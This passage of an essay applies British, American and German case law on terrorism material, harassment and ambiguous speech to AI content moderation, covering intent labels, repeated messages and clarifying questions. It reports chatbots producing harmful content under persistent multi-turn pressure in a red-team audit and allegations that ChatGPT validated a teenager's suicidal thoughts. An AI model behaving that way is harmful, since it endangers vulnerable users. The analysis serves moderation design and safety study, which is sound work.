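The House of Lords explained how these parts fit together in *Regina v G; Regina v J* (2009). G, a prisoner with paranoid schizophrenia, had collected information about explosives and drawn up plans to bomb a local army center. He said he had done it to upset the prison officers. J had digital files on terrorist training and gave various explanations for them. The judges held that prosecutors did not have to show that either man had collected the material for terrorism. J, whose name was Pa Monde Jobe, complained to the European Court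 of Human Rights that his prosecution violated his rights to clear criminal laws and free expression, but the court declared his application inadmissible in *Jobe v. the United Kingdom* (2011).

*R v AY* (2010), in which the Court of Appeal applied the Lords' decision, shows the order of the inquiry. A jury first considers whether the information, by its nature, would be of practical use to a terrorist, rather than useful to people in general. Under *K v Regina*, a document that only encourages terrorism is not enough. The defendant must also know that he has the document and what kind of information it contains. His reason for having it matters only once these points are established.

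AY had explosives manuals and a video on making a suicide vest. He said he had collected them to help Somalis defend themselves against an invasion. Prosecutors wanted the judge to keep this explanation from the jury, but the Court of Appeal held that a jury must consider any excuse that it could possibly find reasonable. A student writing a thesis on guerrilla warfare or a bomb-disposal expert preparing a class might have a reasonable excuse. G's excuse failed because no jury could accept a wish to annoy prison officers as reasonable. The judges agreed that the more dangerous the information is, the harder it will usually be to excuse.

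A moderator could use the same order:

1. Decide whether the output would give someone planning serious harm practical help that goes beyond generally useful information. If it would not, the user needs no excuse.
2. If it would, decide whether the user's explanation makes it reasonable to provide this particular information, and require a better explanation for more dangerous information.

Most users would never have to explain themselves, because questions about train timetables or chemistry homework would pass at the first step. A nurse's explanation fits well if she asks which common medicines are dangerous together for a patient with weak lungs, but not if she asks how to hide the combination from a pathologist. No explanation would justify a chatbot supplying a working design for a suicide vest. Judging the request before the explanation is similar to the order in *Ginzburg*, where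 the Court considered how a work was sold only if the work itself was a close case.

The burden of proof transfers less well to AI moderation. Once a defendant has produced some evidence of an excuse, British prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In 2019, Parliament helped honest people by stating that journalism and academic research count as reasonable excuses. But anyone can type "I'm a journalist", and a moderator that had to disprove it would let liars through.

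A bigger problem is that the first step misses harm that exists only in context. The text to Anna contains no information useful to a criminal, so it would pass that step even if the sender had said he wanted to scare her. Section 57 of the same Act partly fills this gap, because it concerns the circumstances in which a person has an article and his purpose in having it. A moderator needs a similar second route for blocking an output that is harmless in itself when the user states a harmful purpose and the output would serve it. That route would cover both the message to Anna and a street map for a burglary on Friday.

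### Separate labels for intent and content

A classifier can label the user's purpose separately from the material in the conversation. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) give each conversation two labels for every kind of harm. "Intent" means an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and "content" means that harmful material appears in the conversation. Both labels apply to the whole conversation, because a user may work towards something harmful gradually.

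| Intent | Content | What it usually indicates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The user tried and the system refused | A request for lies about a coworker gets a refusal |
| No | Yes | Harmful material appeared after an innocent request | A summary of a forum thread repeats its abuse of a real person |
| Yes | Yes | A safeguard failed, if the system supplied the material | The system writes the lies |
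| No | No | Nothing is wrong | A student asks why people spread rumors |

Different companies can act on different labels. A company that runs a public chatbot might only need to block harmful content, while an employer might also want to know who keeps asking for it. With a single label, neither can tell a refused request from a successful one.

For harm that exists only in context, though, the two labels are hard to assign independently. The friendly message to Anna counts as harmful only because of what the sender said he wanted, so a labeler who misjudges his intent will probably get both labels wrong.

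Berlin and Swanda also measured how often labelers agreed about intent. Three people and three AI models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) used the same detailed rules to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing AI systems. For nonviolent crime, the people failed to agree on 301.0 of every 1,000 conversations (about 118 of the 392), and the models on 84.2 (about 33). For harassment, the rates were 43.4 and 37.9, a difference of only two or three conversations, which is too few to show that the models were more consistent.

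Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Three models with similar training can make the same mistake, while one of three people who disagree may be right. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They have not released their full rules, so outsiders can't check whether the labels were sensible. In the 91 cases where most of the people disagreed with most of the models, they found that the people often filed a conversation under a neighboring category, such as financial harm, and left "nonviolent crime" blank. Some of the human disagreement was therefore about categories and had little to do with judging what a speaker knew or intended.

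Detailed rules helped the models agree. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent 24.1 times per 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations when given a paragraph-long definition, but only 1.0 times when given the full rules of over 300 lines. Most of the remaining disagreements that the researchers checked involved ambiguous cases, such as role play about real people. A person could settle these only by deciding beforehand how suspicious to be of users. Telling the models to be moderately or highly cautious did not solve this, because they interpreted the instruction differently.

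### Two ways to avoid guessing

OpenAI tried to rely less on guessing what the user intends. Its earlier models learned to either comply or refuse, depending largely on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. The training multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety, so a dangerous answer scores low even if it is useful, and a bare refusal scores lower than a safe, helpful answer. OpenAI found that this made answers more helpful and the remaining failures less severe, especially for questions with both good and bad uses.

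Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, recommends instead that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message in that setting and choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. Some requests could lead to such great harm that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. It can grant others even if most senders have bad motives, because the answer would help them do little damage.

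Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot where somebody might hide a tracking device in a car. Perhaps 990 are afraid that a former partner is following them, and 10 want to follow someone. They all typed the same words, so a moderator with no other information must choose one policy for all of them. Answering is probably right, since it helps the 990 search their cars and tells the other 10 little they couldn't have guessed. Under OpenAI's approach, the system could explain where to look and leave out advice on avoiding detection.

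If a user asks how to hide a tracker in his wife's car so that she won't find it, the likely senders are very different people. Intent therefore still matters in Anthropic's method, but as a fact about a group of senders. This helps with the message to Anna, because most people who request such a text are friends, but very few friends would add that she has blocked their number. The text would pass a test of what the output enables unless the test also covered the prompt.

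The method can be unfair to honest people who ask the same questions as criminals. A locksmith who has to open a particular safe may get a refusal because burglars make the same request. A criminal court could not convict him because of other people's intentions, but a refusal is less serious than a conviction. He can also explain his work, which makes an innocent purpose more likely even if nobody can verify it. The company also has to estimate who sends each prompt, because its records show what people typed but very little about what they did next.

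### What a moderator can learn about intent

Moderators, like juries, can't observe a mental state and have to infer it from words and conduct. Counterman kept opening new accounts after Whalen blocked him, so he almost certainly knew that she wanted him to stop.

A chatbot can obtain similar evidence by telling a user how his message might read, for example that Anna may think he is watching her. If he says he wants to scare her, he has stated his purpose. If he says she might well be scared but he wants the text anyway, he nearly meets Kagan's definition of recklessness. The warning can also make a negligent user more careful before he sends the message, whereas a criminal trial comes too late to do so.

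The test concerns what this particular user thought, not how an ordinary reader would understand the message, so it is a poor way to decide what a message means but a better way to decide how to treat the person who asked for it. The user's age, command of English and sense of humor may all affect what they realized, and a moderator usually has little information about any of these. A moderator should not treat clumsy wording from someone writing in a second language as a sign of malice.

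Judges and labelers will agree fairly often when a user states his aim and much less often when he doesn't. AY did not dispute what the documents were or that he had them, yet his first jury could not agree, and he faced a second trial. The requests in HarmBench are deliberately harmful, so agreement is likely to be lower on the vague requests that moderators find hardest.

If a moderator wrongly decides that a user means harm, it denies them an answer and in effect accuses them of bad intent. A woman who asks how stalkers find new addresses, because she has just moved to escape one, may not ask again. A refusal should describe the problem with the output and not guess at the user's motives. If a moderator wrongly decides that a user is harmless, the damage depends almost entirely on what the user receives. Someone who falsely claims to be a teacher can do little harm with a lesson plan on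 propaganda, but could kill people with instructions for a nerve agent.

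## Repetition: when harmless messages add up to harassment

On October 31, 2006, Simon Hardy called a small care business in north Wales to ask why his partner had not got a job there. Janice Hogg, who ran the business with her husband, told him data protection rules prevented her from discussing it. She hung up, and the phone rang again immediately. Records showed 95 calls from Hardy's garage in about an hour and a half. During one call, he said he had a cup of coffee and was "set for the night". He never threatened her, and his question was ordinary.

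The local magistrates dismissed the case, partly because Hardy only wanted an explanation. In the High Court case *Director of Public Prosecutions v Hardy* (2008), Lord Justice Pill held that the calls could amount to harassment and sent the case to different magistrates. He reasoned that the way someone pursues a legitimate inquiry, including how persistently, can turn it into harassment. In one call, Hardy had also recited Hogg's home address and date of birth, which intimidated her. A moderator who checked each call separately would have found very little to object to in the others.

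### Two occasions, and what the sender ought to know

Hardy's prosecutors relied on the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997*. Section 1 prohibits a course of conduct that amounts to harassment of another person, if the person responsible knows or ought to know that it does. A course of conduct against one person requires conduct on at least two occasions, and conduct includes speech. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, or ten years if the conduct makes the victim fear violence on at least two occasions. Victims can also sue under the Act.

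A sender "ought to know" if a reasonable person "in possession of the same information" would think the conduct was harassment. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove that he noticed the risk, as they must for a threat under *Counterman*. Suppose a man leaves two valentine cards on a colleague's desk. A reasonable person might see nothing wrong with the second card if she smiled at the first, but might think it was harassment if her manager had told him in between that she wanted him to stop.

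Courts judge what a sender ought to have known by imagining a reasonable person who has the sender's information but not his personality. *Protection from harassment or stalking* (Card and Molloy, 2016) describes a case in which the court refused to consider the defendant's schizophrenia when making this judgment.

Acts that are innocent on their own can together amount to harassment. In a case about hostile letters between lawyers, Lord Justice Rix gave the example of someone who telephones and hangs up without speaking. One call may be neutral, but many may be harassment because, as Craven (2011) explains in *Iqbal v Dean Manson*, "it is the course of conduct which has to have the quality" of harassment. Rix had already decided that each of the three letters was arguably harassing by itself, so he probably did not need this point to decide the case. Card and Molloy nevertheless treat it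 as part of the court's decision.

The victim can also experience the whole course of conduct at once. In *Kelly v DPP*, a man left three abusive voicemail messages within five minutes, and his former partner listened to them one after another. The court upheld his conviction even though she may have been alarmed only once.

### What joins separate acts together

Two unpleasant incidents do not automatically form a course of conduct. In *Lau v DPP* (2000), a man slapped his girlfriend. About four months later, after they had separated, he threatened her new boyfriend with bricks in front of her. Lord Justice Schiemann did not think this was a course of conduct. He said that harassment becomes harder to establish "the fewer the occasions and the wider they are spread". But he accepted that incidents a year apart could count, for example if someone made a threat every year on the victim's birthday,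 a date that would connect the threats.

In *Pratt v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2001), the High Court quoted this reasoning and added that incidents must be "so connected in type and in context" that they can amount to one course of conduct. Kevin Pratt had thrown a beaker of water over his wife on Christmas Day, and in March he had chased her through the house, swearing. The couple were living together while their marriage collapsed, and between the two incidents he had promised a court not to harass her. The judges upheld his conviction but called the case close to the borderline.

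Gifts and letters do not always amount to harassment. According to the LCCSA's *Robert William King v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), magistrates could not lawfully treat the offer of a plant, a letter and a parcel as a course of conduct amounting to harassment.

Repetition is also not enough if the conduct as a whole isn't harassment. James Curtis and Donna Brand were police officers who lived together, and prosecutors relied on six incidents in nine months. In one, Curtis put his hand against Brand's throat, and in another he pulled the handbrake while she was driving. The trial judge used the phrase "course of conduct" 29 times in his legal directions but never told the jury that the course of conduct had to amount to harassment. In *Curtis v R* (2010), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It said that harassment must be oppressive. It accepted that the incidents were "far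 from trivial" but saw them as outbursts with aggression on both sides, separated by long affectionate periods.

This result is rather uncomfortable, because someone who is frightened of a partner may still be affectionate with him. English law now has an offence designed for close relationships, in section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*. It covers a person who "repeatedly or continuously" controls or coerces a partner, former partner or relative, if this has a serious effect that he knows or ought to know about. For instance, a husband might ask his wife every evening whom she telephoned, where she parked and what she spent. Any of these questions could come up in a happy marriage. After a hundred evenings, she may have stopped seeing her sister to avoid being questioned about it.

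American federal law puts more weight on purpose. The stalking statute in the US Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* requires both a course of conduct and an intent such as to harass or intimidate someone. *18 U.S.C. § 2266* (2019) defines a course of conduct as a pattern of two or more acts "evidencing a continuity of purpose".

| Law | Repetition | State of mind | Effect on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
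| 1997 Act, basic offence | At least two occasions | Knew or ought to have known that it was harassment | Harassment, which includes alarm and distress |
| 2015 Act, section 76 | "Repeatedly or continuously" | Knew or ought to have known that the effect would be serious | Fear of violence on at least two occasions, or serious distress that disrupts daily life |
| US stalking statute (online or by mail) | Two or more acts with a continuing purpose | Intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate, or to watch someone for such a purpose | Reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or conduct that causes, attempts to cause or would be expected to cause substantial distress |

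A continuing purpose can connect acts that look unrelated. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for a gym's opening hours, a short birthday greeting and the bus route to a particular street. The connection may be that all three requests concern a woman who has told him to leave her alone.

### A statute that covered too many distressing messages

Walter Relerford had been an intern at a Chicago gospel radio station. After the station turned him down for a job, he kept calling and emailing its manager, Sonya Blakey, and her colleagues. He then walked into the studio uninvited. Sexual and violent posts about Blakey then appeared on Facebook, and she learned of them from a colleague. Relerford denied writing them. The trial judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

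Illinois law treated as few as two communications "to or about" a person as stalking if the speaker should have known that they would cause a reasonable person significant distress. In *People v. Relerford* (2017), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously held that this part of the law violated the First Amendment and upheld a lower court's decision to throw out Relerford's convictions. The statute did not require a threat, an unlawful purpose or any other crime. It would have covered someone who kept complaining at town meetings about a local business's pollution after the owner had told him to stop.

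The judges struck out the words about communicating "to or about" someone but left the rest of the statute in place. They said the federal stalking law was different because it requires intent.

An AI company that told its moderator to stop repeated, distressing messages would make the same mistake as Illinois. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write her fifth letter about mold in her daughter's bedroom, and each letter is firmer than the last. The letters may well distress her landlord, who has asked her to stop writing, but she is entitled to persist because he still hasn't repaired the wall. An English court would consider whether her conduct was oppressive and whether it was reasonable in the circumstances. A moderator has to consider both questions too, although they are much harder to answer than how many letters she has sent.

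### Eighty-eight turns about one colleague

Suppose a man keeps one conversation with a chatbot open for three weeks and uses it partly to write to Ellen, a former colleague.

- At turn 5, he asks for a birthday greeting.
- At turn 20, he asks for a compliment on a talk she gave.
- At turn 41, he wants to ask whether she got the other two messages.
- At turn 70, he mentions that Ellen's manager has told him to stop contacting her.
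- At turn 88, he asks for "something cheerful" to leave on her windshield.

The last exchange looks harmless on its own, so even an exchange classifier would probably allow it. The earlier turns make it easy to judge, because the notes all go to one person over a short period, and a reasonable person with the information from turn 70 would consider another one harassment. The system should refuse to write the windshield note and could tell the user that Ellen has asked for no further contact.

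Refusing at turn 41 would have been wrong, because many people send a third message thinking the first two didn't arrive. A court can look back and treat the birthday greeting as the start of harassment, but a moderator only has to decide about the next message.

A moderation system should also count messages per recipient, not overall. A dentist's receptionist may ask for 200 appointment reminders in a day, all to different patients. A mother who texts her son every morning sends many messages to one person, but he probably welcomes most of them.

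### Small errors over many turns

Checking more turns gives a moderator more opportunities to be wrong. Suppose a check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns, and its errors are independent of one another. The chance that it flags none of the 200 turns in a harmless conversation is 0.999^200, or about 82%. A company that ended conversations after one flag would therefore wrongly end about 18% of harmless conversations of that length.

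Requiring a second flag, much as the 1997 Act requires a second occasion, seems to solve this, since only about 1.7% of harmless conversations would have two or more flags.

However, real errors are seldom independent. A check that wrongly flags a crime novelist at turn 12 will probably flag her again at turn 13. The average is still 0.2 false flags per conversation, but they may all fall in a few conversations. If each affected conversation gets ten, only 2% of harmless conversations are affected, but requiring a second flag does not protect those users.

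| Flags needed before the system acts | Harmless conversations stopped if errors are independent | Harmless conversations stopped if errors come in tens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 2% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2% |

Clustered errors are also less fair, because they fall repeatedly on the same people. The novelist may get interrupted every time she works on her book, while a user who discusses gardening never has a problem. A company should therefore test whole conversations on many subjects, because it cannot calculate the error rate for conversations from the rate for single turns.

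### Weak clues and a rare harm

A moderator could instead add up clues that mean little on their own, such as a question about someone's working hours or a complaint that she doesn't reply. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a conversation contains ten clues, each 1.6 times as likely to appear in harmful conversations as in harmless ones.

The odds of harm start at 1 to 9,999. If the clues are independent, each multiplies the odds by 1.6, so ten multiply them by about 110. That makes the odds 110 to 9,999, a probability of roughly 1%, or about 91 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The moderator would need 20 such clues before harm became more likely than not.

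Correlated clues usually make the case weaker. A man worried about his missing sister may ask where she works, who her friends are and when she was last online. These questions look like separate clues but have the same innocent explanation. If ten overlapping clues contain only as much information as three independent ones, the probability is about 1 in 2,400.

Correlation can also have the opposite effect. Many users ask when a gym closes, and many mention that a former girlfriend has blocked them. Perhaps each fact is only 1.6 times as likely in a harmful conversation as in a harmless one, but a user who mentions being blocked by a former girlfriend and asks when her gym closes is much more worrying. If the pair is 100 times as likely in harmful conversations, multiplying 1.6 by 1.6 gives about 2.6 and badly underestimates the danger. For the same reason, Rix thought judges must look at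 the acts "as a whole". A moderator that only adds up scores for separate turns will miss the connection between them.

One clear statement is much stronger evidence than many weak clues. If users say "I want her to be too scared to go out" 10,000 times as often in harmful conversations as in harmless ones, that sentence alone raises the probability that a conversation is harmful to about 50%.

### How chatbots performed over several turns

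In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested how four chatbots responded to persistent users over several turns. Their testing program held 420 conversations in English and French, trying to get content in six categories of harm taken from a Canadian bill. In 145 conversations (35%), the chatbot eventually produced the harmful content in full.

Failure rates varied widely between systems. Gemini's app failed in 67% of conversations, ChatGPT's in 38% and Meta AI's in only 5%. A small Claude model, which the researchers tested through the developer interface, failed in 2% of 60 conversations. Meta AI did well because a classifier blocked requests before the model could answer, a method Steel and colleagues call blunt.

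These results show that some companies can protect a conversation of several turns much better than others, but not that safeguards weaken as conversations get longer. Testing that would require sending the same requests both at the start and after many harmless turns. The testers were also trying to defeat the safeguards, and the risk may be quite different for someone who is lonely or ill and simply talks to a chatbot every night for months.

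### *Raine* and the pattern in the flags

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025), they allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. In Fortune's account of the allegations (2025), the chatbot sometimes offered him crisis resources but often did not.

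The parents argue, in part, that OpenAI should have recognized a pattern. They allege that its systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. The parents' *First Amended Complaint* describes their son's decline as "a predictable pattern that OpenAI's own systems tracked but never stopped".

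OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also says a "full reading of his chat history" supports its position. Both sides therefore want the court to consider the conversations as a whole.

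If the alleged figures are right, a system that acted only on single messages with over 90% confidence would have acted on 23 of the 377 flagged messages. A weekly count of flags could have revealed the increase, even though about half were below 50% confidence. Random errors can't plausibly explain so many flags, because at the 0.1% rate in the earlier calculation, 377 false flags would require about 377,000 harmless messages. Clustered errors could explain them, for example if a user were writing a long novel about a suicidal character, but a person who read a few pages could usually tell that it was fiction.

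The figures do not establish that OpenAI is liable. A court may find that the company should have noticed the pattern but that noticing it would not have saved him. *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a news alert about the amended complaint, reports that in October 2025 the family changed its allegation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The family says OpenAI twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards to increase use of the product.

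The case also raises the question of how to apply the phrase "in possession of the same information", from English law, to a company. Hardy knew that he had put his telephone on automatic redial, but a company may have hundreds of flags in a database that no employee has ever opened. It would be odd to let the company plead ignorance of warnings it built a system to produce, so it should treat them as information it possesses.

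The comparison with harassment has limits, since the Raines are suing over a death and an allegedly unsafe product. But English harassment law has a useful answer to the argument that the user started every conversation. In *James v Crown Prosecution Service*, a man was abusive to a woman when she phoned him. The judge dismissed as "hopeless" the argument that these calls could not count because he had not contacted her.

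### What a company would have to remember

The man who writes to Ellen could open a new conversation for each note. A moderator that starts afresh every time would then review the birthday greeting, the compliment and the cheerful message for a windshield separately. The company would have to keep records across conversations to connect them.

Those records would cover everyone, including the great majority of users who never harass anybody. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and an employee could read the records or a hacker could steal them. Some users may stop asking for help if they think the company stores every question. Card and Molloy describe *Howlett v Holding*, in which a man had a woman secretly watched at various times. She knew about the surveillance but not exactly when it was happening, and the judge held that her distress made it harassment. A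 company's safety records are not harassment, but they could make users uneasy in a similar way.

Longer records also produce more mistakes. If the moderator again has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless turn, and it reviews 2,000 such turns from one account, it has about an 86% chance of flagging at least one.

A company can avoid much of this problem by storing less. It could start a record only when a user says that somebody wants no further contact, and store only that fact and the recipient's name. The record would still contain information about Ellen, who may never have used the service, so it should expire. Schiemann's view that widely separated incidents rarely form a course of conduct gives some support for deleting it after, say, six months. The company would then miss someone who sends a threat every birthday, but that seems acceptable if the alternative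 is keeping everyone's conversations indefinitely.

Self-harm is harder, because the warning may be a gradual change rather than one clear statement. A weekly count of flags would reveal less about a user than the messages would, but it would still be sensitive health information. Users should at least know that the company keeps it.

### Could a moderator apply a course-of-conduct test?

An AI moderator can detect repetition within a conversation better than most courts can, because it has the full text in order. But it usually can't tell whether the user sent the messages, wrote other messages on their own, or received a friendly reply.

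The reasonable person test in the 1997 Act suits an AI moderator fairly well. The test is based on what the sender knew, and the sender has often typed part of that into the conversation. The moderator will still know less than the sender, so it will sometimes mistake a tenth unwanted message for the first.

Judges have disagreed a good deal about which acts add up to harassment, as magistrates and appeal judges did in *Lau*, *King* and *Hardy*. Baroness Hale wrote that Parliament left the definition "deliberately wide and open-ended", in a passage quoted in a judgment published by the National Archives. Card and Molloy list several slightly different definitions from the Court of Appeal. Moderators would agree much more often if the company made the recipient's objection the main test for personal messages, with exceptions for people like the tenant who have a legitimate reason to persist.

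How much harm an error does depends mostly on what the system does next. Ten weak clues justify only reading the conversation more closely, asking the user a question or mentioning a helpline. If the moderator called the police on that evidence, officers would visit about 91 innocent people for every one who meant harm. Steel and colleagues point out that an overcautious chatbot loses customers, so commercial pressure corrects that mistake but not the opposite one.

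## Ambiguity: what follows when an innocent reading remains

A message can have two reasonable readings even when the whole conversation is available. Suppose a tennis club's newsletter reports that "Dana took the cash box home on Friday". Some members conclude that she stole the money, others that she was keeping it safe, and nothing else in the newsletter shows which reading is right. Courts have at least four ways of dealing with such a sentence.

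| Rule | What the judge does | Probable result for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| English defamation law | Chooses the one meaning an ordinary reader would take from it | Dana wins or loses on that meaning alone |
| Illinois defamation law | Accepts the innocent reading if it is reasonable | Dana loses unless she can prove financial loss |
| German law on punishing past statements | Must have good reasons for ruling out the innocent reading | The editor escapes punishment |
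| German law on future statements | Counts the damaging reading unless the editor clarifies | The editor must explain the sentence or risk an order not to repeat it |

### One meaning for every reader

In the early 17th century, English courts read ambiguous words in the mildest reasonable sense, to discourage lawsuits. They later switched to the sense ordinary people would give the words, but still assumed there was only one such sense. In 1968, Lord Justice Diplock admitted that different readers of a newspaper would understand the same words differently, but said "none of this matters". Jurors had to agree on damages, so they first had to agree on a meaning.

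The meaning a court chooses can decide a case. In *Stocker*, the trial judge found that Nicola Stocker's husband had probably held her by the neck to silence her, not to kill her. Her Facebook post was therefore false if it meant he had tried to kill her, but close enough to the truth if it meant he had gripped her throat. The UK Supreme Court chose the second meaning, so her defense of truth succeeded.

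The single-meaning rule is harder to defend when both meanings are common. The supermarket chain Asda labeled some of its foods "No hidden nasties" and added that they contained no aspartame, a lawful sweetener. A manufacturer of aspartame sued for malicious falsehood, a claim related to defamation that often protects businesses. The trial judge found that many shoppers would take the label to mean that aspartame might be unhealthy, while many others would think only that the foods were for people who disliked aspartame. He applied the rule and chose the harmless meaning.

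In *Ajinomoto Sweeteners v Asda Stores* (2010), Asda's lawyer defended the single-meaning rule before the Court of Appeal as a compromise. If only the author's intention counted, publishers would nearly always win, and if every reasonable meaning counted, claimants would have all the advantages. Lord Justice Sedley took this argument seriously but refused to extend the rule to malicious falsehood. He called the rule "anomalous, frequently otiose and, where not otiose, unjust", since a business that had lost customers over a label could lose its case merely because other customers had understood the label differently. He had no power to abolish the rule in defamation.

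Sedley's criticism applies to any classifier that must settle on one meaning. If a third of reasonable readers would take a message as a threat, labeling it "harmless" loses that information. A moderator should consider both readings, including how many people would adopt each and how much harm each would do.

### Illinois and the "fixed" parking tickets

From 1962, Illinois judges had to dismiss a libel claim if the words could be read innocently. Some accepted far-fetched readings. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Media Law Handbook*, a statement that an official had "fixed" parking tickets was judged innocent because "fix" can mean "repair".

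The Illinois Supreme Court narrowed the rule in *Chapski v. Copley Press* (1982). Robert Chapski, a lawyer, had represented the mother of a two-year-old girl in custody proceedings before the girl died of abuse. He sued over 13 articles that a local newspaper ran about the case. The lower courts dismissed his claim, partly because the articles could be read as criticism of the legal system. The Supreme Court sent the lawsuit back and held that an innocent reading must be reasonable when the words are read in context and given their natural meaning.

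If a statement has a reasonable innocent reading, that reading prevails even when the damaging one is equally reasonable. The Illinois Supreme Court explained in *Tuite v. Corbitt* (2006) that the rule favors defendants because it covers only claims in which the law presumes damage. Someone who can prove a financial loss may still sue. This limit is sensible, and a moderator could adopt a similar one by preferring the innocent reading until there is some sign of actual harm, such as a recipient asking for the messages to stop.

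*Tuite v. Corbitt* also shows how much judges can disagree about what is reasonable. A book about the Chicago mafia described a million-dollar retainer for the lawyer Patrick Tuite, after which everybody "figured Tuite had it all handled". When the defendants were convicted anyway, the narrator wondered why nobody had killed him. An appeal court thought the passage could describe confidence in an excellent lawyer. A dissenting judge thought it plainly meant that Tuite had taken money to fix the trial, and that the innocent reading required "a gyration of Olympian proportion". The Supreme Court revived Tuite's claim but kept the rule, which Justice Freeman would have abandoned.

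### "Soldiers are murderers"

German law places stricter limits on a court's power to punish. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Soldiers-murderers* decision (1995) concerned four people convicted of insulting soldiers. One had hung a blanket at a crossroads during NATO maneuvers with the English words "A SOLDIER IS A MURDER", and another had handed out a leaflet saying that soldiers are trained to be murderers.

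The court quashed the convictions. It held that judges may not punish someone for the damaging meaning of an ambiguous statement unless they have first given conclusive reasons for ruling out the other possible meanings. The lower courts had not considered whether the protesters were condemning war and soldiering in general rather than accusing particular German soldiers of a despicable crime. In everyday German, the word for "murderer" can also describe someone whose killing was not legally murder. But judges may ignore remote meanings that neither the words nor the circumstances support.

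Three of the eight judges dissented in three of the four cases. Judge Haas wrote in her dissent that the lower courts had understood the words correctly and that no other reading was possible.

German courts still apply this rule, and not only in criminal cases. In March 2026, the Federal Administrative Court cleared a soldier whom a lower court had barred from promotion for 18 months (*Freispruch wegen fehlerhafter Interpretation eines Instagram-Posts*, 2026). He had linked to a report about a man who pushed a woman under a train, and had written that the asylum status of "such people" was poison for society. The judges could not rule out that he meant only migrants who had committed serious crimes. Workplace discipline is probably the closest legal comparison to suspending a user's account.

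### *Stolpe* and the chance to speak more clearly

Manfred Stolpe, the premier of the state of Brandenburg, had been a church official in communist East Germany and had dealt with its secret police, the Stasi. Stasi files listed him as an unofficial collaborator. In a 1996 television program, a Berlin politician said that Stolpe, "as we all know", had served the Stasi for over 20 years. This could mean that Stolpe had agreed to work for the Stasi, or that he had knowingly given it useful information without such an agreement. Stolpe denied ever working for the Stasi and asked a court to bar the politician from repeating the statement.

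Germany's highest civil court chose the milder reading and ruled against him. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 25 October 2005* (2005) overturned that decision. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The meaning of a statement is what a neutral and reasonable audience would understand. If a considerable number of such people understand it differently, it is ambiguous.
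2. Punishing someone for one reading of an ambiguous past statement can frighten other people out of lawful speech.
3. An order about future statements is different, because the speaker can still choose clearer words.
4. Having to be clearer does not deter anyone from speaking, since speakers can still say what they mean.
5. Clarification also protects the person whom the damaging reading would harm.
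6. A speaker who refuses to clarify therefore cannot rely on the innocent reading. The court must consider every damaging reading that is not far-fetched.

Even then, the court doesn't automatically grant an order. It must weigh reputation against free expression. For a factual claim, it also considers whether the speaker can prove the claim or has at least researched it carefully. The speaker can also avoid an order by seriously promising not to repeat the statement without clarifying it.

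The fourth step is the weakest. People may avoid a subject if any reasonable misreading could bring a lawsuit, even one that ends only in a request for clearer wording. Asda's lawyer raised a similar problem in *Ajinomoto* when he asked how authors could know what they may say if several meanings counted. Clarification can also make a slogan too clumsy to use, as in "Soldiers are murderers in the colloquial sense."

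The objection is much weaker for a factual accusation against one person. The Berlin politician could have said that the Stasi's files listed Stolpe as a collaborator but that Stolpe denied working for it. This would have taken a few more seconds and been more informative.

### Why a chatbot should usually ask first

When a chatbot decides whether to answer, the output does not exist yet, so the user can still clarify the request. This makes *Stolpe* a better guide than the 1995 decision for most ambiguous requests. The burden is also lighter, because the user can clarify in a sentence, without a lawyer. If a short question would distinguish an innocent request from a harmful one, refusing without asking it denies an honest user help for very little benefit.

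The politician's clarification would have reached the television audience, but a user clarifies only to the chatbot and may be lying. If other people will read the output, the system should therefore include the clarification in it, as with Alan Pryce's biography and the message to Anna. For example, if the tennis club's editor says that Dana was keeping the money safe, the system should include that in the newsletter.

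This doesn't work for information that the user keeps. An unverified answer should justify releasing such information only when the release would be tolerable even if the user were lying.

The system should ask the user a question only if the harmful reading is realistic and the reply could change the response. The question should be about the task ("Is this for a medicine his doctor has prescribed?"), not the user's character ("Are you planning to hurt him?").

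### Seven responses to one request

Suppose a man asks: "How can I get my dad to sleep through the night without him knowing I gave him anything?" He may be exhausted from caring for a father with dementia who spits out his tablets. He may also want his father unconscious for some other reason. The possible responses are:

1. Answer the part that is harmless on either reading, such as how light, noise and coffee affect sleep.
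2. Ask whether a doctor has prescribed something that the father won't take.
3. Answer in part. If the son says yes, the system can explain that hiding medicine in food needs a doctor's or pharmacist's approval and that crushing some tablets is dangerous. It should not suggest a drug or a dose.
4. Refuse, if he says he wants time to search his father's desk for the will.
5. Send the conversation to a human reviewer, if he then asks which sedatives a blood test would miss.
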